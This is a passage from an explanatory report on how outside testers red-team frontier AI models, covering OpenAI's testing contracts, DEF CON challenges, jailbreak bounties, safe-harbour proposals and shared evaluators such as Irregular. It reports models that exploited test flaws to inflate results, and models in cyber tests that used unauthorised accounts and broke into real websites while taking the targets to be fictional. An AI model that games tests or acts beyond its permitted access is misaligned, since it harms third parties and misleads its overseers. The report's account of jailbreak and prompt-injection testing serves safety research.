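The flaws probably won't be spread evenly. Good threat modelling should direct testers to the worst areas. If the six areas contained 80 of the 100 flaws, the testers would find 66. But staff have often already worked hardest on the risks they know about. If that left only 40 flaws in the six areas, the testers would find 33, and a successful campaign would still miss two thirds of the flaws.

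OpenAI does disclose some of these limits. It stated that the GPT-4 system card did not cover custom fine-tuning (further training by customers) or images. For GPT-5 it named four priorities: planning violent attacks, jailbreaks, bioweapons, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology. Nearly 200 early-access partners also gave feedback on that model, but their feedback came from real uses and is a poor substitute for deliberate attempts to break it.

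Testing can also miss problems that are within its scope. Jailbreaks were in scope for GPT-5, but SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken the model. An outside firm that examined GPT-5 also reached different conclusions from OpenAI and Microsoft. Its representative, Gojsalic, told CyberScoop that the two companies have other priorities when they release products.

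### What the testers sign

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with organisations that assess its models before release. OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red-teaming, which it describes as stress-testing safeguards in detail. Red-teamers in the network aren't obviously freer than these assessors, because they also work under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI warned applicants that projects often stay confidential indefinitely.

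The non-disclosure terms oblige an assessor to keep what it learns secret and use it only in its work for OpenAI. OpenAI says the agreements allow it to share information it otherwise could not. This claim has some merit, because OpenAI has let some organisations test models with the safeguards removed and let others read a model's reasoning traces, where they might notice the model deliberately doing badly on a test. However, the terms also mean that OpenAI can act against an assessor who goes public with a concern.

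Under a separate clause, assessors may use their work for research or teaching if the use isn't commercial, they reveal nothing confidential, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it requires approval so that it can protect confidential information and check the facts, but the excerpts do not limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer. As written, OpenAI could refuse to approve an accurate report that contained nothing confidential, or delay approval until after the launch, when fewer people would read it. This power goes further than a right to redact, because a refusal blocks the whole report.

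OpenAI points to reports that appeared after its review, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on o1 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI does let outsiders publish, then, but readers can't tell from the approved reports how many others it blocked, or what the drafts of the published ones contained.

The contract defines confidential information very broadly. The definition covers OpenAI's business and technology, the assessor's own work, the terms of the contract, and anything an assessor discovers by using a model version that the public doesn't have on the proposed publication date. Suppose an assessor finds in March that an early version rates job applicants differently by ethnicity, and OpenAI releases a later version in May. Her finding remains confidential because the version she tested was never released. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but she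 would still need its permission to say that it had existed.

Another excerpt is less restrictive and, judging by its different wording, comes from a different kind of agreement. It ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the generally available version. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual assessors may have obtained better terms. SecureBio would seem to need better terms, because its own rules give developers no authority to hide unfavourable findings.

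OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. It says the field needs stable funding and that "no payment is ever contingent on the results", so an assessor doesn't lose a fee by reporting a serious flaw. But the promise doesn't cover future work, and OpenAI still decides whom to hire for the next model.

OpenAI gave readers more information with which to judge one of its reviews. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. Outside assessors then reviewed OpenAI's methods. The company published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, much as Feffer and colleagues had urged developers to do.

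### Complaints about the programme

One complaint is that the pool leaves people out. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African among GPT-4's testers. He told Murgia that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me" and gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Roya Pakzad, who works on technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi. The model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, and later versions still displayed overt stereotypes about marginalised communities. A team that worked only in English would not have made that comparison. GPT-4o's testers spoke 45 languages between them, which was an improvement, but that figure doesn't show how many hours they spent testing in each.

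Gillespie and colleagues also criticise payment in credits and prestige, but this seems not to have been the norm for GPT-4. Most of the testers Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour, the rate Ofcom cites, and OpenAI promised to pay everyone in its network for project work. Gillespie and colleagues describe their essay as a set of observations, not an empirical study. Their complaint may fit other companies, or the minority of GPT-4 testers who were not on that rate, better than it fits OpenAI's programme as a whole.

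Pay also doesn't make up for all the psychological harm the work can cause. Red-teamers spend hours imagining how a harasser or a trafficker would behave, and then read the model's responses. Gillespie and colleagues compare them with content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. They say red-teamers also risk moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values even for a good purpose, which moderators mostly don't face. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Gillespie and colleagues warn that non-disclosure agreements have historically kept workers from speaking up about their conditions. That silence would make it hard to know whether such support is any good.

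The time available also seems to have shrunk. GPT-4's red team worked over six months. In 2025, CyberScoop described the combined internal and external testing of GPT-5 as lasting weeks. Hours per person may not have changed much, as the figures above suggest, but they are more useful when spread over several months. OpenAI can then retrain the model partway through and have the same people check whether the repair works, which is harder to do in a few weeks.

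Another problem Ahmad and colleagues raise is that outside experts often have research or business interests of their own. Early access to a model gives them a head start over competitors who weren't invited, and another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Other developers recruit outsiders differently, though Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, describe these arrangements too briefly for more than a rough comparison. Anthropic and Microsoft encourage their own red teams to consult experts on specific harms, so the outsiders advise employees instead of joining a standing network. Anthropic also paid crowdworkers, who had no special training. Google has promoted its in-house team of "ethical hackers", including in a short documentary. OpenAI's open call gave people with no connection to the company a clearer way to take part than any of these, although OpenAI still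 chose who joined.

### Method advice from the company under test

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outsiders on how to test models like the company's own. Much of the guide concerns the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may fail a long task in a simple harness and complete it in a better one. OpenAI therefore asks anyone measuring what its models can do to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding tool. It also sends evaluators specific guidance on getting the strongest performance out of a model.

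Much of this advice is sound, and some of it works against OpenAI's interest in a reassuring result. In a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute, models performed up to 59% better when they could use ten times as much text. An evaluator who stopped at the lower limit would have underestimated the danger. The guide also asks evaluators to check whether a model really did the task. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours after METR removed successes that exploited flaws in the tests.

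But a company that writes advice for its own examiners influences what they look at. The guide leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers didn't intend. It warns that safeguard testers may exaggerate a problem if they give an attacker too large a budget, which is true but also gives a developer a ready objection to an unwelcome finding. Evaluators who all begin with Codex and the same guidance may also come to share blind spots, the danger that the 2020 proposal mentioned in a footnote. OpenAI hopes the guide will inform national and international standards, which would spread its advice to evaluators who never work for OpenAI.

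OpenAI soon had a reason to reconsider the access it gives outside testers. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of two outside cyber tests. In one, the UK institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what a real attacker could achieve, and GPT-5.6 Sol used outside accounts and services without permission. In the other, Irregular, a security testing firm, left the models connected to the internet by mistake when configuring the test, and one of them broke into a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target.

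OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it handles their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, but it had not yet restricted either. The incidents show why a developer might want tighter control, but testers asked for those conditions because tests without them don't show everything a model can do. If OpenAI grants fewer such requests, the tests will be safer to run and will probably find less.

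On 22 September OpenAI told outside assessors which four areas it wanted them to examine and gave them seven principles to follow. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle is that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish. Google had asked for the same thing nearly three years earlier. A delay protects users while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed, and it also lets the developer announce the repair when the public first hears of the problem. OpenAI has since invited four organisations to work on its premises, with protocols for scope, disputes and publication, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

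## Open participation: the DEF CON event of 2023 and the bounty programmes

At a public event, people can volunteer to test AI models instead of being chosen by the company, as OpenAI's outside testers are. In August 2023, more than two thousand people queued for a turn at making chatbots misbehave at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. A company can't choose only friendly testers for such an event, but companies have kept a large part in writing the rules and judging the results.

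### Fifty minutes and 21 challenges

Three organisations ran the Generative Red Team Challenge: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, a nonprofit that wants more people to have a say in AI; and Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's organisation. Their announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists the models' developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. The National Science Foundation and the Congressional AI Caucus supported the event, but the announcement gives no budget.

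About 2,500 people lined up on the opening day. Each participant got 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops and could attempt 21 challenges, which came up in random order. Anyone who tried them all had an average of less than two and a half minutes for each. The challenges included making the model get a sum wrong, describe an invented sea or mountain range as real, give a false account of a political event, and claim that some group of people was worth less than others. The organisers based the challenges on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the White House.

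Independent judges reviewed successful submissions and awarded points. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500, which NVIDIA had donated. Cody Ho, a computer science student at Stanford, came first with 510 points.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models and exchanged 164,208 messages. If everyone used the full 50 minutes, they spent about 1,870 hours on testing, close to the upper estimate for OpenAI's experts on GPT-4. But that time was spread over eight models, an average of about 234 hours each, while OpenAI's experts tested only one. The announcement does not include the number of submissions the judges accepted.

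The organisers also tried to influence who came. SeedAI and its partners sponsored 220 people from 18 states, including community college students, and Black Tech Street brought more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa. Without such help, an open event in Las Vegas is mostly accessible to people who can afford the trip.

### What the organisers published, and when

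The organisers planned to publish their first findings in October 2023 and a full transparency report in February 2024. News coverage of the report, such as *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), dates from early April, nearly eight months after the event, which is a long time for products that developers update every few months.

The report's main finding was that the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the executive summary, which says that models tended to agree with people who sounded sure of themselves, even when those people were wrong. One model wrote about Qatar's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant producer. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*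 reports that Chowdhury, a co-author, concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. A crowd of ordinary people is well suited to finding this kind of problem, which a professional looking for clever attacks might not think to report.

The companies had a good deal of influence over the exercise. Humane Intelligence led the design of the challenges "in equal partnership with the LLM companies", the White House and civil society groups. Some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, whose models were under test. They wrote that they had done the analysis independently, but they sent the report to all the design partners for review before publication. The data didn't show which company's model had produced each answer. The systems also weren't equivalent, since some developers supplied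 research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra layers of protection. Customers could therefore learn about chatbots in general from the report, but not whose chatbot had failed most often. The eight competitors may not have been willing to take part on any other terms.

### The 2024 event: reporting flaws with evidence

The next year's event, Generative Red Team 2, was "less flashy and more procedural", according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). Participants tested OLMo, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI's language model, together with WildGuard, a model that screens out harmful requests and answers. A single bad answer was no longer enough; the winner of the prize for best single submission, writing for CSET, explained that the aim was to find major flaws in the model.

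*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at which 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports over two days. Each report had to show that the problem was important, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the model's published documentation. The organisers had deliberately filled this documentation with claims that no model could meet.

An invented example shows why a single failure wasn't enough. Suppose that, according to its documentation, the filter stops 95 of every 100 harmful requests. A participant who gets one request through hasn't disproved this, because five in every 100 are expected to get through. She has to find a type of request that gets through much more often, say 40 times in 100, and run enough trials to show that the result wasn't luck. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't report only the filter's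 failures.

Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, while volunteers acted as ombudspeople for the participants. Each report needed something like a small peer review. The panel sent most of them back at the first stage, usually because they demonstrated a kind of failure that was already well known.

The judges also changed the rules partway through. During the first day they introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the smaller award for them. This frustrated one security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to build a systematic case and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the $7,400 they paid out.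 The judges seem to have used their discretion well, and McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping two tiers, with limits. But participants had no say in the change, and a less scrupulous developer could use the same power to stop paying for embarrassing findings.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation seemed to allow this use, and the panel then revised it to rule the use out. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to protect responsible users, but it did not alter the model, and many people never read a model's documentation. Judging a model against its developer's own claims also works less well when the developer promises very little, because testers then have little to disprove.

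### What a finding costs

Prize programmes make it possible to estimate the price of outside testing. In 2024 Anthropic ran a bounty with HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, to test a new safeguard for its model Claude. The safeguard used classifiers, AI filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received ten forbidden questions. The top reward of $15,000 was for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all ten.

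According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 800 people applied to Anthropic's bounty programme, and Anthropic invited 405 after considering their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Of these, 183 actively took part, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, presumably mostly for partial successes. The paper estimates that participants worked 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, so the average pay was about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29. Most of the experts invited to test GPT-4 earned about $100 an hour. A bounty is cheaper partly because the participants bear the risk of finding nothing.

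Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week in February 2025 when the public could try to break an improved version of the classifiers, which refused fewer harmless requests. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answered and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants got all eight answered in the last two. Anthropic decided that one had found a universal jailbreak, another was a borderline case, and the other two had not found one. It paid all four, $55,000 in total.

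The results don't show that an open crowd beat an invited one, because the filters had changed, there were two fewer questions, and an automated grader gave participants quick feedback that a real criminal wouldn't get.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models and used simulated tools. Automated judges ruled first, and experts from the UK institute could hear appeals. The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and shared a prize pool of $171,800.

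| Programme | Participants | Effort | Accepted findings | Prize money | Cost per accepted finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty, 2024 | 183 | about 4,720 hours | no universal jailbreaks | $95,000 | cannot be calculated |
| Anthropic's public demo, 2025 | 339 | about 3,700 hours | 4 complete passes, 1 of them universal | $55,000 | $13,750 per pass |
| Gray Swan and the UK institute, 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million attempts | over 62,000 | $171,800 | $2.77 |

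A finding in Anthropic's demo cost about 5,000 times as much as one in Gray Swan's contest, mostly because the sponsors counted different things. Anthropic paid only people who had defeated the whole defence, while Gray Swan's contest counted every broken rule, including thousands that must have resembled each other. The researchers later selected 4,700 of the best attacks as a permanent test, and the contest cost about $37 for each of them. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario, so counting each combination of model and scenario once gives 968 findings, at about $177 each.

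None of these prices includes the staff who wrote the tasks, ran the platform or judged the entries. At the 2024 DEF CON event, each of the 200 reports needed a small peer review, so the judges' time could easily have been worth more than the $7,400 in prizes. A small company that copies these programmes to save money should also budget for judging.

### Who writes the rules

A fully open programme prevents the developer from selecting only friendly testers, because someone who embarrassed it last year can come back. But many bounties aren't fully open. Anthropic turned away about half the applicants to its 2024 programme, and its next one, with rewards of up to $25,000, was by invitation only. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company wanted to give participants timely feedback. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for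 biological risks into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Companies have good reason to vet people who will spend weeks trying to extract information about biological weapons, but vetting also allows them to select friendly testers again.

Published rules also let the developer decide what counts as a flaw. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which mainly covers AI agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of the company's own information, and ways around its account controls. A hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify, and jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's own teams assess the reports. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI wants each problem to have a clear remedy and won't reward requests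 for "general product improvements". The main finding from DEF CON in 2023, that chatbots tend to go along with users' mistakes, would probably not earn a reward under these rules.

Such rules work well for faults that a company can fix one by one. OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security weaknesses had rewarded people for finding 409 of them since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. It is much harder to write a rule for a model's general tendency.

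Developers helped pay for Gray Swan's contest, but government institutes coordinated the judging, which shows that a sponsor need not control everything. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but the published results identify each model and show how often attacks on it succeeded. Claude models resisted the attacks best. Readers of the 2023 DEF CON report couldn't compare models this way. The researchers planned to release the test cases publicly but keep the leaderboard private, so that developers would not just tune their models to known attacks and others could not misuse those attacks.

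### What crowds find and what they miss

Crowds are best at finding flaws that anyone can see in a chat. They can also supply languages and cultural knowledge that a company's staff lack. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes how, in late 2024, the Singapore government and Humane Intelligence had more than 350 people in nine countries test four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

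Harder defences stop more of the participants in an open contest, but can still leave the sponsor with many successful attackers. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box held in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part actively. About 98% of the active participants solved the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

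A crowd is more likely to miss a flaw that requires rare expertise than one that is merely hard to find. In a hypothetical event with 2,000 participants, if each has a 0.2% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 98%. But if only a virologist could recognise the flaw, and one entrant in 5,000 is a virologist, the chance that the crowd includes one is about 33%, and she might spend her time on something else.

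Anthropic got around this by having its own staff do the work that required expertise. They wrote the questions, and the automated grader compared each answer with that of a model without safeguards, so participants did not need to know chemistry to see whether they had succeeded. This is a sensible use of a crowd, but it only tests whether the filters work. Participants could not tell whether a dangerous question was missing from the list.

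Self-selected testers also tend to look for the same things. The documentation at the 2024 DEF CON event contained many claims about OLMo, but most reports were about getting past the model's filter. McGregor and colleagues think they could judge all 200 reports partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. A more varied crowd would have raised questions about medicine or foreign law that the panel might not have been able to answer.

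That event also showed that finding the cause of a problem can depend on inside access. While going through the reports, the panel discovered that it had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Participants had been running into the effects for hours but couldn't see the setting that caused them.

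### The legal risk of testing without an invitation

Everyone in these programmes had permission, but many independent researchers test released products without it and with much less protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) examined the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Their terms of service commonly forbade users to bypass safeguards or produce harmful content, which ruled out much of what a red-teamer does. A company could close the account of anyone who broke these terms, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

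Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check how common this was. In one public case, an artist found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account, which cost him hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

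Researchers also risked lawsuits in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It isn't clear how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to make a chatbot break its rules. But when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

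Even a small risk can change what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues report that some preferred milder topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. These observations came from informal conversations with people who had done the research anyway, so they leave out anyone too worried to start.

Several of the companies already had safe harbours, promises not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Most covered only traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher could rely on the promise only as long as the company approved of her.

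### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue anyone whose research followed its published disclosure rules. Researchers would have to respect people's privacy, stay within the systems the rules covered, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would no longer be the only judge of good faith, because in a dispute a court could look at what the researcher had done.

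The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers to admit, and those organisations would be responsible for any misuse. Companies unwilling to do that could offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review, and restore the accounts of anyone found to be doing honest research.

Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection depends on conduct, so criminals who called themselves researchers would not get it if they broke the law or the disclosure rules. This addresses the legal problem better than the technical one, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious account long before a court considers the case. They also acknowledge that companies could delegate admission to a few friendly partners and leave out their critics. A company's promise also cannot protect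 anyone from criminal prosecution.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises the survey as finding that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the argument to US lawmakers in June 2024, pointing out that Congress encouraged bounties and protections for security research but not for AI safety research.

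### One report for many developers

A researcher with legal protection still needs somewhere to send her findings. In a 2025 paper on disclosing AI flaws, Longpre and others found that reporting was not streamlined and that a report written for one organisation was of little use to another. *FLARE-AI*, a follow-up that Longpre also led, surveys 12 reporting systems and provides a working form.

The 12 reporting systems in the survey had little in common. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Researchers had asked the team where to report flaws that affected several developers' models, and the answer was often to fill in a different form for each company. Gray Swan's contest suggests that such shared flaws are common, since many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. If a researcher gives up after the first form, the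 other developers may never hear about the flaw.

The new form has six required fields and accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. The researcher can send the finished report to several developers, security coordinators and public registries at once, or download it and decide for herself what to do with it. A company would find it harder to bury a report that others already had. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but this doesn't commit those companies to act on the reports they receive.

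### What companies have adopted by 2026

After reading an early draft of the safe-harbour proposal, OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left some doubt about which activities it covered.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. A company that does so recognises good-faith testing as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over it, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work. According to CyberScoop, it can also display a banner on its HackerOne profile, so researchers can check that they are covered before they start. HackerOne named Anthropic among its clients but did not name any adopters of the standard in its announcement. The protection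 applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. Someone who tests a shop's chatbot may therefore have to find out which company's model it runs on and whether that company offers the same protection.

Researchers can still lose their accounts. In October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j said that OpenAI had disabled his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after he posted about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected. He denied using OpenAI's service to find or exploit the weakness, and by 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what led to the ban, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. Only he has described the events, and he was investigating a television, not an AI model. Even so, he needed someone outside OpenAI to hear his appeal, and a promise not to sue would not have helped him because nobody had sued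 him.

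## Evaluators shared by several developers: Scale AI, Irregular and Epoch AI

A developer that needs test results before a launch usually hires a firm instead of waiting for volunteers. Few firms can test advanced models, so competing developers often hire the same one. This spreads the cost of specialists, but it also means that a problem at one firm can affect all the developers that use it. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, which worked for Meta's competitors. A mistake at Irregular, a security-testing firm, affected four developers. Epoch AI, a research institute, kept quiet about OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark that is used to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' models.

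### Scale AI's offer to test a model once

Scale AI, which built the platform for the 2023 DEF CON event, mainly sells training data to AI developers. By 2024 it was also offering to evaluate their models and advertising thousands of trained red-teamers. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, authorised Scale to assess models on its behalf. Scale was the first outside evaluator to get this role, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Until then, the institute had done its voluntary testing with large companies.

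Under the agreement, a developer of any size could have a model tested once and share the results with a network of safety institutes in ten countries. A small company would not have to repeat the testing for each government. Scale AI, which had an obvious interest in saying so, argued that governments would save money too, because building their own testing infrastructure would be slow and expensive and probably wouldn't meet the demand.

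The institute and Scale would design the tests together, so developers had no control over the questions. But developers could still decide whether to take part and whether to show the institutes their results. Scale compared the tests to college readiness tests. If applicants could see their scores before deciding whether to send them, colleges would receive mostly good ones, and the institutes could expect the same. Scale named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, so a good result would have revealed little about whether a model was dangerous.

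### Meta's stake in Scale

Four months later, in June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. The shares carried no voting rights, but Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work and kept a seat on Scale's board. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, calls him Meta's chief AI officer.

Scale promised to remain independent and protect its customers' data, but some customers did not want to rely on that promise. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, although it had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, but said it had started before the deal.

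These customers were mostly buying training data, and they feared that their orders could show Meta what they were working on. An evaluator can learn even more about a developer's plans, because it may use a model weeks before anyone else. Scale would also be grading both Meta's models and those of Meta's rivals, while Meta owned nearly half of Scale. Even if Scale graded them all honestly, the rivals would have had trouble believing it. It is unclear what became of the government's testing arrangement, or how many developers had used it.

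Three security deals from 2026 give frontier developers less reason for concern than Meta's stake in Scale. In October, Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, which protects sensitive data while AI systems process it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Cohere signed a letter of intent to buy Aisle, whose tools find flaws in software, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*. Neither Opaque nor Aisle mainly tests other developers' models. Dreadnode does sell automated security tests for AI models, and Infosecurity Magazine put its reported price at $95 million. But its buyer, CrowdStrike, is a cybersecurity company that doesn't compete with the frontier developers.

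### One mistake, four developers

Irregular has about 35 employees and is one of the few firms that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. It builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In 2026 it mistakenly left some of these tests connected to the internet, and models broke into the systems of real organisations, including the website mentioned earlier, which shared its name with a fictional target. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the models had been told they had no internet access.

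According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found the problem by reviewing its old tests. It began the review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular had no part in that attack, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces to OpenAI's internal tests. The UK institute's incident, described earlier, was also separate. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models.

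The public found out over the next seven weeks.

| Developer | First public statement | Incidents disclosed | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | 3, and a fourth later | a misunderstanding with Irregular, and too little checking by both |
| OpenAI | 4 August | 1 | a misconfigured testing environment |
| Meta | 5 August | 1 | a misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | 3 | problems in its partner's testing processes, since changed |

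The developers' figures total nine incidents, although several seem to have involved the same website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario and argues that the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic described a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same cause are still separate.

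### Who accepted responsibility

Meta blamed Irregular in the statement quoted in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Anthropic accepted more of the blame, writing that both companies should have checked the internet connections before testing and watched the logs more closely, and that it would make repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

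The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter with questions about Meta's own arrangements for containing models, detecting unusual behaviour and approving tests with weaker safeguards. Those questions are reasonable. A developer that hands over an unreleased model with weakened safeguards can ask for proof that the test environment is secure, even if another company built it.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, even less time than SecureBio had with Astra. Developers choose their own launch dates, so they probably caused some of that pressure. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the labs and Irregular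 had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four labs separately losing control of their models would be stronger evidence of what the models can do. This usefully corrects the idea of four unrelated escapes, but it doesn't excuse the models' behavior.

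Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but revised that view after a longer investigation. It concluded that its models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and too willing to risk harm to finish a task. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic warns that simulations may not predict how the models would behave in the real world.

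Irregular, by contrast, wrote that the website incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any one model, since most frontier models could easily have broken into the site. This conclusion was convenient for the developers who pay Irregular. A client that accepted it might have repaired the test environment without examining its model's reasoning.

### How a rare error reaches every client

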